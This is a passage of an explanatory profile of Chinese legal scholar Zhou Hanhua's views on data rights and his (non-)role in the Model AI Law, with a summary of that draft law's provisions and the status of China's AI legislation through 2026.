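He proposed national regulations on opening public data, which would extend his earlier work on government information. In his view, private companies should generally be free to refuse to share data, and rivals should be free to make their products work with a company's systems if they could. Only the largest platforms would face special rules, set in advance, to stop them from using their data to block competition.

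In December 2022 the Party leadership and the State Council issued a policy known as the "Twenty Articles on Data". It created separate rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell data products. Zhou Hanhua interpreted all three as rights of use that did not require deciding who owned the data, and wrote that the theoretical debate could now stop.

Qi Yingcheng (2024), in *个人数据收益共享的法实现*, proposed a shared property right that would let individuals earn money from their data without excluding other users. Bodies such as data trusts would act for these individuals. This design avoids much of the anticommons problem because no holder could block the others. Cheng Xiao (2024), in *论个人数据经济利益的归属与法律保护*, agreed with Zhou Hanhua that individuals did not need a separate ownership right. But Cheng argued that their existing rights in personal information already covered its economic value,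 and that companies should not get all of that value.

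## Did he lead the drafting of a Chinese AI law, and what has he said about AI?

No public record shows that Zhou Hanhua took part in drafting an AI law. Zhou Hui (周辉), an associate research fellow at the same institute, led the team that drafted the Model AI Law. Zhou Hanhua's only known remarks on AI are from a June 2021 interview, in which he favoured broad principles and left open whether China needed an AI statute. As far as public reports show, the government had not published a draft AI statute by early December 2026.

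### Who wrote the Model AI Law

DigiChina identified Zhou Hui as the team's leader in August 2023, a week after the draft came out. He was deputy director of the CASS Cyber and Information Law Research Office and chaired a research project on AI ethics and regulation. The same article separately mentions Zhou Hanhua for his account of the stalled 2005 data law, so DigiChina is unlikely to have confused the two men.

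The author list of the latest version supports this. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025), by Zhou Hui, Cao Yanlin and colleagues, has thirty authors, and Zhou Hanhua is not one of them. Zhou Hui is listed first, and the other names are in nearly alphabetical order.

Press reports of the launches do not mention him either, including Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), on version 2.0, and a Legal Daily report on version 3.0. He may have advised the team or reviewed its work informally, but that is unconfirmed.

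Zhou Hanhua has one indirect link to the 2025 launch. The China Law Society's research society for network and information law hosted it, and he was a vice president of what was apparently the same body in 2017. Its president by June 2024 was Jiang Wei, according to Peking University Law School's *Peking University Center for Digital Law*. Zhou's old post gave him a reason to attend the launch, but there is no evidence that he did.

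He was also not in the group that wrote a second scholars' draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which appeared in March 2024. Zhang and Yang wrote it with colleagues from several other universities.

In a January 2026 China Daily report, a scholar named Zhou called a sound legal framework a "safety valve" for AI. This was also Zhou Hui, whose full name appears in China Services Info's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. A third man, Zhou Guangquan, speaks on the subject as a senior member of the legislature.

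### What the draft would do

The team released version 1.0 on August 16, 2023, according to Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First "Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0 (Expert Draft)"*. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) gives all 73 articles in English and Chinese. According to an explanation issued with the draft, it was a reference for legislators and a second version would follow.

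The main tool is the negative list (Articles 23 and 24). A company would need a government permit before it developed or offered any AI product on the list. For other products, it would only have to file basic information, such as the type of algorithm and a safety self-assessment, within 10 working days of launch.

To get a permit, an applicant would have to be a legal entity set up in China and headed by a Chinese citizen. It would also need specialist staff for safety and human supervision, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. The regulator would check the paperwork within 10 working days and normally decide within 45 days of accepting the application. A company that went ahead without a permit could be fined up to 4 percent of its previous year's revenue.

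The draft does not say which products belong on the list. A new National AI Office (Article 12) would lead the work of compiling it and have to publish it at least six months before the law took effect. The office would weigh a product's importance to the economy and society, and the harm that could follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it. This test fits security threats better than accidents, since a system can also do harm when nobody has attacked or misused it. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the group that organised the translation, told DigiChina that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on what went on the list. The main weakness of version 1.0 is that the same text could support very light or very heavy regulation.

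Two articles of the draft deal with human control. Article 4 sets out the principle that people must always be able to supervise and control AI. Article 50 requires providers of listed products to ensure that a person can step in or take over at any time while the system is running by itself. Article 50 is much stronger. The draft's general penalties apply to breaches of Articles 34 to 51, so Article 4 has no penalty of its own.

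### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

| Version | Launch | Main contents or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | August 16, 2023 | Negative list, National AI Office, extra duties for developers of foundation models |
| 2.0 | April 16, 2024 | Filing only above a certain number of users, an ethics committee, special AI zones, more support for open-source AI, new intellectual property rules |
| 3.0 | March 29, 2025 | A "safe harbor" from some liability for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers, rights for users, regular checks on whether policies still suit the technology |

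Zhou Hui explained version 2.0 in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a forum in a Beihang University journal. Companies that only did research, or had few users, would no longer have to file anything. The team chose a negative list over a scale of risk levels because AI changes quickly, and unclear levels would raise companies' costs and make it hard for them to plan. Zhou Hui also wanted a single authority for AI so that several agencies would not regulate the same thing.

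Version 2.0 was also more generous to developers, offering tax credits for spending on safety and, under certain conditions, reduced liability for those who provided open-source AI for free. Zhou Hui suggested easing companies' duty to protect personal information while they develop foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can build products on. This would loosen data protection, Zhou Hanhua's field, but he is not known to have commented on it.

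Some of the team members describe their draft as the stricter of the two scholars' texts. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (2025), by Wang, Zhu and three colleagues who are all on the version 3.0 author list, calls the Model AI Law's framework "centralized" and "precautionary". It describes the rival draft as more flexible, with the heaviest duties reserved for "critical AI", such as foundation models above a certain level of capability and AI used in critical infrastructure. However, the Model AI Law could be lighter in practice if the negative list were short.

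### Similarities to the data law

Article 43 of the Model AI Law would require developers of foundation models to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise their research and development, and to publish a social responsibility report every year. The gatekeeper clause of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) already requires large platforms to do much the same for personal data.

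Both texts also require the company to write fair and open rules for the businesses that depend on it, and to stop serving those that seriously break the law. The drafters probably adapted the clause from the PIPL, which had been in force for nearly two years. They could have done this without Zhou Hanhua's help, so the similarity is not evidence that he influenced them.

The copied clause may not work as well for AI. The PIPL applies it only to large platforms, but Article 43 covers foundation model developers of any size, and the draft does not define "foundation model". A small start-up could therefore need an outside supervisory body before it had any customers.

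Article 69 is closer to his principle of incentive compatibility because it gives companies a reason of their own to build good compliance programmes. If a company broke the law but its programme passed an evaluation, the regulator would treat the breach as minor and impose no punishment. In criminal cases, prosecutors could decline to charge the company or recommend a lighter sentence.

But Article 69 has a more obvious source. It refers to a pilot scheme on corporate compliance, under which prosecutors could already be lenient with companies that reformed. The article also does not specify who would do the evaluation. This matters because a company could set up a programme that looks impressive on paper to escape punishment, an abuse Jing Lijia warned about in data protection.

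The permit system looks more like the one in the 2005 CASS draft data law, but it is less demanding because most companies would file after launch and, from version 2.0, many would not file at all.

### What Zhou Hanhua has said about AI

In June 2021, DigiChina asked Zhou Hanhua whether China would follow the European Union, which had just proposed a detailed AI regulation. The question arose from a provision in the draft PIPL on automated decisions, such as the prices a shopping site sets for each customer.

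Zhou began by describing two scandals, in which companies had used algorithms to charge customers different prices for the same thing and delivery platforms had used them to put riders under severe pressure. He said the PIPL's rules responded to these problems and followed two common international criteria, that people should be able to understand an algorithm's decisions and hold someone accountable for them.

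He wanted the rules to be modest, because "the entire new economy is built on big data and algorithms". He called personalised service the secret of the big technology companies' success. He admitted that most legal researchers lacked technical expertise, so they struggled to specify how to judge whether a deep learning system was explainable or fair.

Zhou said the law should set principles and leave the details to regulators and companies. He said more detailed AI rules would surely come, but he could not say whether China should experiment first or go straight to a law like the EU's, and he thought "all options should be explored."

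This fits his work on data and has the same weakness. Regulators may understand an algorithm no better than legal scholars do, and the companies that understand it best often profit from it. A principle such as fairness will achieve little if nobody outside the company can check whether an algorithm meets it. The Model AI Law goes a little further, because Article 36 would let users demand an explanation when an AI product greatly affected their rights, and complain if the explanation was unreasonable. But the provider could take the industry's technical level into account when responding.

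Zhou Hui has argued more firmly for a statute. At the Peking University forum in June 2024, he said that existing rules conflicted with each other and that a basic law would make regulation more efficient. He also wanted more precise rules on ethics. In a December 2024 lecture, reported by Nanchang University, he said that ethics reviews were too abstract and varied too much from case to case, that leading companies lacked practical guidance, and that review panel experts were not always representative or neutral. He concluded that China should move toward governing AI by rules.

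Zhou Hanhua has made no known public statement since 2023 on generative AI, an AI law or the risk of losing control of advanced systems. His 2023 paper against data ownership is about data, but it is relevant to companies that train AI, which would have fewer owners to bargain with if his view were adopted. His few documented views on AI predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and there is no good evidence of whether he has changed his mind.

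### Where the legislation stands

China has so far taken one of the two routes Zhou Hanhua described in 2021, which is to experiment first. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write separate rules for each new problem.

| In force from | Subject of the rules |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Algorithms that recommend content |
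| 2023 | Deepfakes and other synthetic media |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public |
| September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content |
| March 2026 | Ethics reviews of AI projects |
| July 2026 | AI companions that imitate human personalities |

Narrower rules therefore already cover some of what the Model AI Law proposes, including filing and ethics review. China still has no dedicated AI regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads, and other ministries cover their own fields. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting innovation and strengthening supervision but sets no detailed duties for companies.

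Plans for a single AI law have become less definite. In June 2023, the State Council's annual plan included preparations to submit a draft "Artificial Intelligence Law" to the NPC Standing Committee. In April 2025, Zhou Guangquan, vice chair of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, told a Beijing forum that a comprehensive law was not urgent. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) reports that he was also reluctant to copy the EU's risk-based approach.

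AI legislation came up again in the plans of May 2026. The State Council called for faster work, going further than the Standing Committee, whose plan kept AI at the research and drafting stage. The State Council also wanted rules on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights and supply chain security. Its phrase "comprehensive legislation" does not necessarily mean a law with the 2023 title, and the work could lead to several laws.

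Scholars at Zhou Hanhua's institute disagree about when China should pass a unified AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng, a research fellow there, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China should continue with rules for particular fields and pass a unified law when conditions were right. He argued that industries use AI in such different ways that a law covering them all could end up as empty principles. He wanted legislators first to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work. Zhou Hui responds to this kind of argument by saying that the existing rules rank too low in the legal system and cover too little.

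According to the Legal 500's mid-2026 guide, no official draft of the AI law had been published. In November 2026, Liu Taizong of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's top prosecution office, said at a conference in Wuzhen that prosecutors would work with legislators and government bodies to advance "the AI law". China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026), which quotes him, gives no date for the law and does not mention a draft.
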